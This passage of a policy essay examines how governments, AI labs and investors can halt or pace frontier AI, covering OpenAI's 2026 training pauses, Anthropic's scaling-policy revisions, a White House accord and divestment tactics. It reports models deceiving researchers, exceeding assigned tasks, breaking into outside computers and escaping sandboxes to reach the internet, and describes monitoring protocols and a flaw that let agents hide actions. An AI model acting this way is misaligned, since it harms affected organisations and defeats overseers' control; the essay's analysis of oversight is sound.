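Simeon's examples work because each country can regulate its own market, and a lax country mainly endangers itself. Regulating superintelligence would require at least the few countries able to build it to act together, which is still far from a world government. Ball himself had joined OpenAI by July 2026 and signed the employees' letter. He wrote that a slowdown could start with just the United States and China.

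That kind of agreement leaves less power in one place, but it may also be easier to break. The Biological Weapons Convention created no powerful authority, and the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale. As long as frontier training needs enormous data centres, inspecting AI should be less intrusive than inspecting biology, because inspectors can count chips without watching individuals. But as training methods improve, inspectors will have to examine smaller and smaller sites. The objection about concentrated power is therefore fairly weak against a short ban and gets stronger the longer the ban lasts.

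The voting rule also matters. Under the superintelligence statement, the prohibition lasts until certain conditions are met, so if lifting it required unanimity, any one member could make it permanent. If the ban expired every few years unless all the members renewed it, any one of them could end it. If five members each had an independent 10% chance of error, at least one would wrongly use such a veto 41% of the time, while a majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But powerful countries rarely let others outvote them on security, so the United States and China would probably join only a body that gave each of them a veto.

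## How a company refuses, and how to tell whether it has

No international body can yet forbid a dangerous model, so a company that fears its own work has to stop itself. It can do this credibly only if it sets a threshold, tests for it, names who can stop the work, stops it, says what would restart it, and lets outsiders check. OpenAI took most of these steps between July and November 2026. It paused training twice, restricted one model and shelved another. By mid-November it was selling a successor to both.

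### Setting a threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards, both during development and before release, for a model that reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, but OpenAI does not have to give the model up. On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level and that its safeguards were good enough, and it began the release two days later. A threshold of this kind leads to a refusal only if the company judges that its own safeguards fall short.

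A company can also change the threshold when a model comes close to it. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework, eleven days after saying it could not rule out the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards. Outsiders can test this claim by applying the old and new texts to the same model. If the old text would have stopped the model and the new one wouldn't, the company has weakened its commitment. OpenAI did rate Astra under the existing definition before changing anything. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a process for updating and approving the document, but because the company approves its own changes, it could approve a weaker version.

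### Pledges that a company can withdraw

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI analysed drone footage. That June the company published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. The list ruled out certain uses but left Google free to develop the underlying models. Google kept its pledge on weapons for almost seven years.

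In February 2025 Google removed the list, without needing approval from anyone outside the company. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote in a company blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but no longer rules out weapons.

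Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a set of additional safeguards the company must introduce as its models reach specified levels of ability and risk. The first version, from September 2023, also committed Anthropic to pause development if it became able to build more powerful models before it could meet their safety requirements.

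Even under that version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments, if a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. A footnote in the October 2024 version made the exception much wider. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its model would then add little to the total risk.

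Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the main rule depend partly on where Anthropic's rivals stand. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and risk reports.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training would not have helped anyone, and that unilateral promises no longer made sense while competitors raced ahead. He had a point, since rivals were only a couple of months behind. But a company in such a close race will seldom have the lead that the new rule requires. If every developer adopted the same rule, none would stop when the race was closest, which is when they have the strongest reason to cut corners.

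Chris Painter of METR called the change understandable in the same article, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. *Transformer*, a publication on AI policy, overstated the change in its headline, "The end of voluntary pauses". OpenAI paused training twice in the following seven months, though only after its models had got out of control.

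Version 3.0 may be a more honest account of what Anthropic would have done anyway, but it still leaves the company to decide whether its lead is significant. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Anthropic is winning the race. If that is right, part of the condition for a pause may already hold, and outsiders could reasonably ask Anthropic whether it agrees.

### Testing for the threshold

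A model can pass or fail a test for the wrong reason. Astra scored 100% on a test of whether it could turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so memorization is unlikely to explain the first result.

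Testing how a model will behave is harder than testing what it can do. In one of OpenAI's tests, each task began just after an automatic reviewer had blocked one of the model's actions. The model passed if it stopped or looked for a safer alternative, and failed if it retried a similar command or bypassed the reviewer. OpenAI's model Astra never tried to bypass the reviewer, and OpenAI called it the company's most aligned model to date.

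On 9 September, six days after the release began, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also clarified how a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack related to Astra's training. That relationship matters because a model trained on situations like those in the test may behave well there but badly elsewhere.

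OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model failed its tests. Drawing on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Since a new model brings in customers, the cancellation is good evidence that the tests could change a commercial decision.

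Outsiders can't tell what pass mark OpenAI's scrapped model missed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done, but this doesn't give a score that a later model would have to reach. To prove that GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard its predecessor had missed, OpenAI would have to publish the test, the pass mark and both models' results.

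### Naming who can stop the work

A bad result changes nothing unless somebody has the authority to act on it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an unusually specific rule for trouble during training and testing:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.
2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system's bringing up the activity.
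3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule makes stopping the default, so a worried employee doesn't have to prove the danger to a manager who wants to carry on. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, so the company has a financial reason to monitor less.

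The rule protects only against activity that the system watches. Before the July incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the models its staff used and its main training runs, and left out some other work in which models used tools. It has since extended the monitoring to every evaluation and reinforcement learning run in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.) An outsider would notice such a gap mainly when the company learned of an incident from its victim or long after the event.

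Ending a whole project takes more authority than pausing one run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether the committee sees every decision or can overrule the managers. Outsiders can't distinguish a committee that never uses its power from one that has none, so a record of the cases in which it had overruled managers, and what the company gave up in each, would be better evidence of its power than an organisation chart.

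### Stopping the work

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then made decisions about other work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

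A partial pause can fail even if the company keeps its promises. If it moves its chips from the paused run to other training, it spends as much as before and may progress almost as fast. To tell whether development has slowed, outsiders need to know the total computing power used for it, which companies rarely publish. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused great cost and delay to frontier research. That is plausible, but only figures for computing use could show how much development stopped.

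A company refuses work when it withholds the work until a condition is met, so the work might never happen, whereas a delay only postpones work the company has already decided to do. Whether a step counts as a refusal or a delay therefore depends on what would have happened if the problem had persisted. The table applies this distinction to OpenAI's decisions.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What happened next | Refusal or delay? |
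|---|---|---|---|
| July | The research prototype involved in the attack | No return announced | Refusal, but after paying for the model |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks | Mostly a delay |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted under new safety and security requirements | Temporary refusal |
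| September | General access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities | Testers got access first, with wider access for defenders to follow | Restricted release |
| 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Resumed after repairs | Temporary refusal |
| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra appeared on 17 November | Delay in releasing a new model |
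| Since 1 October | Frontier training with live internet access | Still in force in mid-November | Refusal of one method |

OpenAI's handling of the prototype comes closest to an outright refusal. OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off researchers' access. But OpenAI had never intended to sell this model, so it gave up far less than it would have by abandoning Astra.

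Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially released Astra only to businesses, so that they could deal with their own vulnerabilities. This was a sensible way to give defenders a head start, but the release began only 27 days after OpenAI first said that the model might be at the Critical level. Restricting the release would not have satisfied someone who thought such a model should not exist.

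When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up one version and delayed its customers' next upgrade by two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October it had planned to launch. OpenAI says it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This was still a sacrifice, because the company had already paid to develop the model and was competing with Anthropic for business customers.

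The two training pauses lasted 25 days altogether. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. At that rate, 25 days would lower it by about 0.07 points. The pauses may have lowered it more than that, because OpenAI used them to repair specific faults. Neither pause lasted long enough to show whether OpenAI would keep training paused for a year if the repairs failed.

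### Stating what would restart it

A company that pauses without setting a condition for restarting can resume whenever it loses patience. In August, OpenAI said that its largest run would wait until smaller experiments had tested its safeguards and given it more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on 28 August. On 20 September, OpenAI began another pause after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The August repairs had left a gap, whether or not that model belonged to the restarted run.

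OpenAI tested its repairs more aggressively the second time. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found weaknesses that let them reach the live internet and communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut models down before it resumed training on 1 October. It said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

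Such a test is a better condition for restarting than a date, because it can fail. But OpenAI designed the test and decided that the result was good enough. It also disclosed the restart about three weeks later, in its October announcement of the new security measures. Until then, anyone who had heard only about the pause would have believed that the work was still stopped. A company could avoid this by announcing its condition for restarting when it stops, and publishing the evidence that it has met that condition before it resumes.

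OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that agents practise instead in an "offline world" of stored web pages. OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify broader access, but it hasn't said what those safeguards would be. Of OpenAI's refusals since the summer that apply during development, this is the longest-lasting. The stored pages are also a good substitute, since OpenAI says training does not need the live internet. The restriction will be harder to keep if a rival gets better agents by training them online.

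Development has otherwise continued. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language report, says both reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model at the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters. A funder who refused only models at that self-improvement level could have paid for GPT-6 Astra in September but would have had to refuse its successor about eleven weeks later.

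### Letting outsiders check

OpenAI had already tried a closer form of inspection during the summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions.

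The pilot found faults the company had missed, but its terms limited what the public could learn. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify this.

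Some secrecy is legitimate, since an evaluator might pass trade secrets to a rival and a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker. An evaluator could keep such details confidential and still state publicly whether a fault was serious and whether the company had fixed it. If the company can suppress those conclusions too, readers cannot tell whether a report that mentions no serious faults has had them removed.

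The pilot covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, so it could not confirm that training had stopped. To check a pause, evaluators would need a list of every training run and the computing power each one used. They could compare the total with the data centres' records to detect any run the company had left out. They would also have to be there on the day the company decided to restart. One researcher from each organisation could not do all this in three weeks.

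### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

Dario Amodei proposed making such access permanent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, if as badly aligned, could cause catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to spread across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

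He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He argued that current models give researchers far more to study. If he is right, a year of delay should reduce the risk more now than it would have then.

Embedded evaluators are the first step in Amodei's plan. They would have access much like an employee's, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for other companies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because bank supervisors get their authority from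 the law, while a company that invites evaluators can change their terms or ask them to leave.

Amodei's plan is to pace AI development rather than refuse to do it. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" but taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, and letting evaluators confirm this. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) more explicitly called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

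That last sentence is a promise to refuse, but it depends on the company's own belief. Anthropic could keep the promise in good faith and never stop, because people who think their work is safe seldom change their minds just as it becomes profitable. A condition that outsiders could check, such as a failed safety test, would make the commitment stronger.

The November essay also outlines a possible law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limits come closest to refusing a technology, because their purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei writes that Anthropic has voluntarily taken first steps towards the framework and hopes to formalise them. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting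 companies police themselves and points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time.

Other executives accepted different parts of the plan. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Outlook India reports that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

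Mark Zuckerberg saw less need for a common slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he cited Meta's delay of its Muse model. The delay shows that a company can hold back a release without an agreement, but not that every company will, or that any company will hold back development.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which would lose sales if developers bought fewer chips. On 29 September he and Zuckerberg signed a White House accord that makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology and sets no common pace. Amodei signed it too, so readers can infer little from the signatures about what any of them thinks of his plan.

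### What the White House accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page agreement between President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. "Super Intelligence" in the title means advanced AI in general, including models already on sale, not only AI that far exceeds humans. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order issued the same day directed the government to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

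The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the main clauses. Each company agrees to:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not break into technical systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company corrects any problems;
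- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and ensure that the company corrects the problems they identify.

These clauses do not oblige a company to stop. They set no capability threshold and do not expressly allow the auditor or the committee to halt training or a release. The closest requirement is the duty to correct problems, which a committee might interpret as a reason to pause until the company had fixed them. But the company could also fix them while training continued. After the July attack, OpenAI could have complied with every clause without pausing anything, as long as it repaired the faults.

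Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is also voluntary. It doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so each company can choose its own evaluator and agree on terms as restrictive as those of OpenAI's pilot. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* quotes Trump as seeing "tremendous self-policing" among the companies.

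The commitment could still make a later refusal easier. Companies that monitor their models during training are more likely to find a danger before release, and a board committee that receives an alarming report can't easily claim ignorance. Zuckerberg called the commitment to controls and audits a significant positive step. The signatories agreed to meet to set common standards, which could include a threshold for stopping, and the text says governments may eventually turn its steps into law. If Congress enacted the clauses as written, companies would be legally required to look for problems and correct them, but could keep training in the meantime.

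## How an investor refuses

An investor can't halt a training run, but the company running it may need the investor's money. The investor can withhold that money by declining to buy newly issued shares or bonds, or to join a private funding round. Selling listed shares doesn't change how much cash the company has, because the buyer pays the investor.

### Where the money goes

Suppose a pension fund had considered buying 10 million shares in Anthropic's November sale at the offer price of $83. The table excludes bankers' fees and uses the first day's closing price, about $97 according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026).

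| What the fund does | What happens next | What Anthropic loses |
|---|---|---|
| Declines the new shares | Nobody else buys them | $830 million |
| Declines the new shares | Others buy them at $83 | Nothing |
| Declines along with many other funds | The price of all 956 million new shares falls to $80 | About $2.9 billion |
| Buys the shares, then sells them on the exchange at $97 | Another investor pays the fund $970 million | Nothing directly |

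The second row is the realistic one for a fund that declined alone. Demand was so strong that the banks handling the sale used their option to sell extra shares, which raised the total from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion. Even if a joint refusal had cut the price to $80, Anthropic could have raised the same sum by issuing about 36 million more shares, roughly 0.2% of all its stock.

Selling shares can still hurt a company indirectly by lowering the share price, because the company then raises less from its next share sale and the shares it gives employees as pay are worth less. But the price has to fall very far to matter much, and the fall hurts shareholders first. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November 2026. Jensen Huang abruptly resigned as chief executive during that period, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Based on figures in UA.News' *Пенсійні фонди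 мають до $706,6 млрд в акціях ШІ*, the fall would have cut the value of the stake that CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, had held in June from about $11 billion to $5.8 billion, but it took no cash out of Nvidia.

In *Financing Our Final Hour* (2024), Kemp, Belfield and colleagues find that divestment (selling holdings in a company or industry) has had a negligible financial effect on tobacco, gambling and arms companies, because campaigners mostly targeted publicly traded shares. They think divestment works by making an industry disreputable, which makes it easier for governments to regulate. For example, investor campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions accompanied the diplomacy that led to treaties banning them.

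Lenders may soon have more power over AI developers than shareholders do. A University of Cambridge report on divestment found that most new financing for fossil fuels comes from bank loans and bonds rather than shares. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic would like to use debt at some point. If an investor bought Anthropic shares from other shareholders, sold them on principle, and then bought newly issued Anthropic bonds, only the bond purchase would give the company money.

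### Why an investor might refuse

Kemp and colleagues give six motives for large institutions to stop financing catastrophic risks. They sympathize with divestment campaigns, and their work contributed to Cambridge's decision to sell its fossil fuel investments.

- Ethics: it is wrong to finance or profit from serious harm.
- Law: some institutions have legal duties to consider such risks, and may acquire more.
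- Survival: a university or pension fund that is meant to last indefinitely needs a civilisation to last in.
- Profit: a responsible portfolio may earn as much as an ordinary one.
- Risk avoidance: regulation, lawsuits or a bad reputation can destroy an investment's value.
- Universal ownership: an investor so widely diversified that its returns depend on the whole economy loses when one company damages the rest.

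Risk avoidance has become more relevant to AI since Kemp and colleagues wrote. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Damage to a company's reputation can also cost it far more than a contract brings in. Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that Dow Chemical's $5 million contract to make napalm for the Vietnam War probably cost it billions through boycotts and difficulty in recruiting. AI developers could also have trouble recruiting, because they compete for a small number of researchers.

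The evidence that investors can exclude a sector without losing profit is less reassuring for AI than for fossil fuels. A study cited by Kemp and colleagues found that leaving any single sector out of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, made no significant difference to returns over three decades. But AI companies now make up so much of the market that leaving them out is a much bigger bet. Lider's *Veliki mirovinski fondovi smanjuju izloženost američkim dionicama*, a Croatian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, notes that investors who insisted on diversifying in recent years lagged behind the market.

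Universal ownership has the same weakness. As AI companies grow, a diversified investor's financial interest moves closer to theirs. Suppose a fund has 2% of its assets in AI companies, and a faster race would raise their value by 20%, adding 0.4% to the whole portfolio. If the race might also cause a catastrophe that destroyed half the portfolio, the fund should oppose it whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeded about 0.8%. With 10% of its assets in AI, the fund would gain 2% from a faster race and should tolerate a risk of up to about 4%. An investor with only AI shares should tolerate a risk of up to 29%.

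All of these thresholds fall if the catastrophe destroys the whole portfolio, as extinction would, but even then the calculation includes only financial losses. Each fund also has a financial reason to leave the campaigning to others, because a fund that owns a thousandth of the world's assets pays for its own campaign but receives only a thousandth of the financial benefit.

Some investors accept the premise anyway. Railpen, which manages the pensions of British railway workers, calls itself a universal owner and concludes that it has a duty to understand and act on the risks AI poses to the companies it invests in and to the economy. But an investor can meet that duty by asking companies questions, and most institutions that have addressed AI's risks have done no more than that.

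### Six tactics

Kemp and colleagues list six tactics, from the least confrontational to the most. The last column applies them to Anthropic.

| Tactic | What the investor does | Applied to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | Votes its shares and files resolutions | Cannot outvote the founders, who hold 50.1% |
| Protest | Criticises the company at shareholder meetings or sues it | Possible with very few shares |
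| Request | Asks governments, as an investor, to regulate | Possible without owning any shares |
| Divest | Freezes, reduces or sells its holdings | Withholds money only if it also declines new shares and bonds |
| Reinvest | Funds an alternative that reduces the danger | Could pay for companies that test or secure AI |
| Acquest | Buys the company to change it or close it | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price, if the founders agreed to sell |

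Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, would have to spend about two thirds of its assets to buy Anthropic at that price. Voting costs less but is nearly as hopeless without the founders' support. The Tech Portal reports that a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and public shareholders can't outvote it either. Kemp and colleagues point out that a company dominated by its founders can change quickly if someone persuades them. Amodei says he would stop if he thought the work couldn't be done safely, so an investor would need to change his estimate of the danger.

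At companies with ordinary voting rules, investors have started to press for changes on AI through shareholder proposals. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) counts 18 that came to a vote in 2025. Eight won more than 20% of independent shareholders' votes, and five of those won more than 30%. According to the consultancy Sodali & Co's *Investor expectations and company disclosures on governance of AI*, no such proposal has yet succeeded, though they attract nearly double the support of comparable environmental and social proposals. Investors mostly want boards that understand AI, a formal policy on its use, and disclosure, but a company could grant all three and still build the same model.

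The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) is the largest attempt so far to ask investors what they could do. It drew on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors and on 60 interviews, with investors from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia. At the roundtables, investors discussed which real-world aims they could pursue, which specific actions they could take, and what would help them. Most participants came from stewardship teams, the staff who vote shares and talk to companies, and worked mainly on listed shares. They would carry out the first three tactics. Other staff at the same institution usually decide whether to join a funding round or buy a bond, so a study of stewardship teams covers the part of investing where a refusal withholds the least money. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares to vote when the initiative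 published its report in April.

Pressure from investors can also take too long to work. Kemp and colleagues recommend voting and protest when these can be expected to change a company within a reasonable period, such as five to ten years, and harsher tactics when they can't. Their example is Legal & General's investment arm, which warned companies two years before it divested. An investor who shares Amodei's fear of catastrophic damage within six to twelve months, and follows the usual schedule, would still be trying to persuade the company when the damage occurred.

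Drawing on interviews with 11 people involved in investor campaigns, Kemp and colleagues suggested that an investor should also ask whether the company can change. Many arms companies could give up their nuclear contracts and survive. Amazon could probably do without frontier models too, since it had a large business before them, but Anthropic sells little else. By this reasoning, an investor should try to persuade Amazon to change and refuse Anthropic new money.

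### Whether a campaign could work

According to Kemp and colleagues, investor campaigns do best when there is an obvious villain who acts with intent, a "hero" offers a better alternative, the campaign is well organised and well funded, and investors have leverage over the companies. They rate climate change high on villains, heroes and leverage, and it already has a campaign. For advanced AI, they rate the villain and the hero "mixed" and investor leverage "medium", and find no campaign.

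The ratings are rough judgements. For autonomous weapons, the ratings of both the villain and the hero differ between the paper's table and its text. The conditions are also not strictly necessary. The paper gives nuclear weapons a low rating for alternatives, yet reports that institutions with $1.5 trillion in assets exclude the companies that make them.

Of the ratings, leverage changed most in 2026, though it rose only briefly. Kemp and colleagues consider all six tactics most useful when a company is raising new money, and most companies raise the most in their first share sale. SpaceX, which owns xAI, held its sale in June and Anthropic held its own in November. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before its sale, which added over $100 billion. That would cover the purchases and leases due within twelve months three times over, so shareholders will have little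 to withhold until the company needs money again. The Korea Times describes OpenAI as the next major listing, which would give investors a third opportunity to use these tactics.

The "no" for a campaign also needs qualifying, because a coalition of investors already presses technology companies to adopt ethical AI practices, and PRI, a UN-supported network of investors, gave it an award. A campaign like the one against nuclear weapons would instead ask investors to exclude AI developers.

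The villain rating is still mixed. In 2026, AI systems from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, which gives campaigners a specific harm to object to, but neither company intended it. If the advocacy groups proved in court that developers had knowingly built catastrophic models, the rating would have to rise. The hero rating is mixed because, as Kemp and colleagues wrote in 2024, the companies building the most capable AI also do much of the safety research. An investor looking for the responsible alternative to OpenAI might well have chosen Anthropic, and so funded a frontier model.

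For dual-use technologies, Kemp and colleagues propose a slower procedure that they call engagement:

1. Investors compile a catalogue of the technology's uses and misuses, and of the components, materials and knowledge it requires.
2. They draw up a supply watchlist of companies at high risk of developing harmful versions.
3. They draw up a demand watchlist of buyers and funders likely to put the technology to malicious use.
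4. They agree guidelines with the companies, which might include disclosing contracts in areas of concern, refusing to work with blacklisted partners, publishing ethical rules and holding special board sessions.
5. They treat companies that keep to the guidelines as safe investments and escalate against the others, starting with votes.

This procedure works well when the danger comes from the customer, but badly when it comes from the model. Kemp and colleagues mention the surveillance cameras that Cisco helped install in Chongqing, China, a sale that a demand watchlist could have flagged in advance. But Anthropic publishes its safety policy, refuses some military uses and has promised a board committee on safety, so it might well qualify as a safe investment even though it warns of existential risk in its own prospectus. Investors could fix this by adding a capability threshold to the guidelines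 and having outside testers apply it.

### Norway's wealth fund

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the country's oil and gas income and is worth about $2.3 trillion. Guidelines from 2004 bar it from owning companies that help make nuclear weapons. MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny* lists 14 excluded defence and engineering companies, among them Boeing, Airbus, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended exclusions, and the central bank's board usually agreed. The excluded companies kept making the weapons after the fund sold its shares, but the council then published its reasoning in full so that other investors could use it.

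In August 2025 Norway's sovereign wealth fund sold its shares in the American manufacturer Caterpillar because Israel had used the company's bulldozers in the Palestinian territories. The US State Department objected. On 4 November, Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while a committee reviewed the rules. HotNews.ro's *Mutare șoc a Norvegiei, care suspendă regulile de investiții etice ale fondului*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, quotes the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, as explaining that the guidelines might have forced the fund to sell its shares in the world's largest companies, after which it would no longer have been a broad global index fund. Seven companies (Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Broadcom) made up 16% of the fund's shares.

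The risk was real, because a UN investigator had criticised Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft that July over their business in Israel. Investor.bg's *Норвегия замразява етичните съображения за инвестиции на инвестиционния си фонд* also quotes an opposition politician who thought parliament had acted out of fear of President Trump, which the government denied. More than half of the fund's assets are in the United States, so both explanations may be true.

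Excluding the seven companies could raise or lower the fund's returns, but either way the fund, which pays for a quarter of Norway's public spending, would stop tracking the market. For example, if the seven gained 20% in a year and all the others gained 5%, the full portfolio would return 7.4%, against 5% for one without them. If the seven fell by 40% instead, the full portfolio would lose 2.2% and the other would still gain 5%.

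*The Government Follows Up on the Parliament's Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, 2025) sets out the temporary rules. The council still monitors companies and passes its findings to the central bank, which may talk to the companies, vote, or sell shares under its ordinary investment mandate. Neither body may use the exclusion procedure. In the following year, the fund made no divestments based on the council's work.

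The committee reported on 15 October 2026. Blueconomy's *Norvegia, il fondo sovrano pronto a investire nelle armi nucleari* describes three of its proposals:

- The fund could own makers of nuclear weapons components if they are based in an allied country that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as a nuclear power.
- The council would lose its right to recommend exclusions, and the central bank would decide.
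- The fund would drop its test of whether armed forces use a company's weapons in violation of humanitarian law.

The committee argued that Norway's security situation had changed and that the country depends on these companies' weapons. Stoltenberg called it paradoxical for Norway to rely on its allies' nuclear deterrent and buy arms from companies its fund may not invest in. The Norwegian Red Cross replied that investing in such weapons signals to the world that they are acceptable. ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026) reports that the council's head, Brandtzæg, has threatened to resign if the proposals pass. He believes the old procedure kept politics out of decisions about individual companies. The government will publish its own plan in spring 2027, and parliament must approve any change.

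Norway's fund refused to invest in arms makers for about two decades, but that policy came under threat once the same rules might apply to companies the fund felt unable to sell. Norway never considered excluding a company because its AI might endanger humanity, so the case doesn't show how it would have decided. An exception for allies would be even more damaging in AI than in nuclear weapons, since it would let the fund own every leading American developer.

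### When the index chooses

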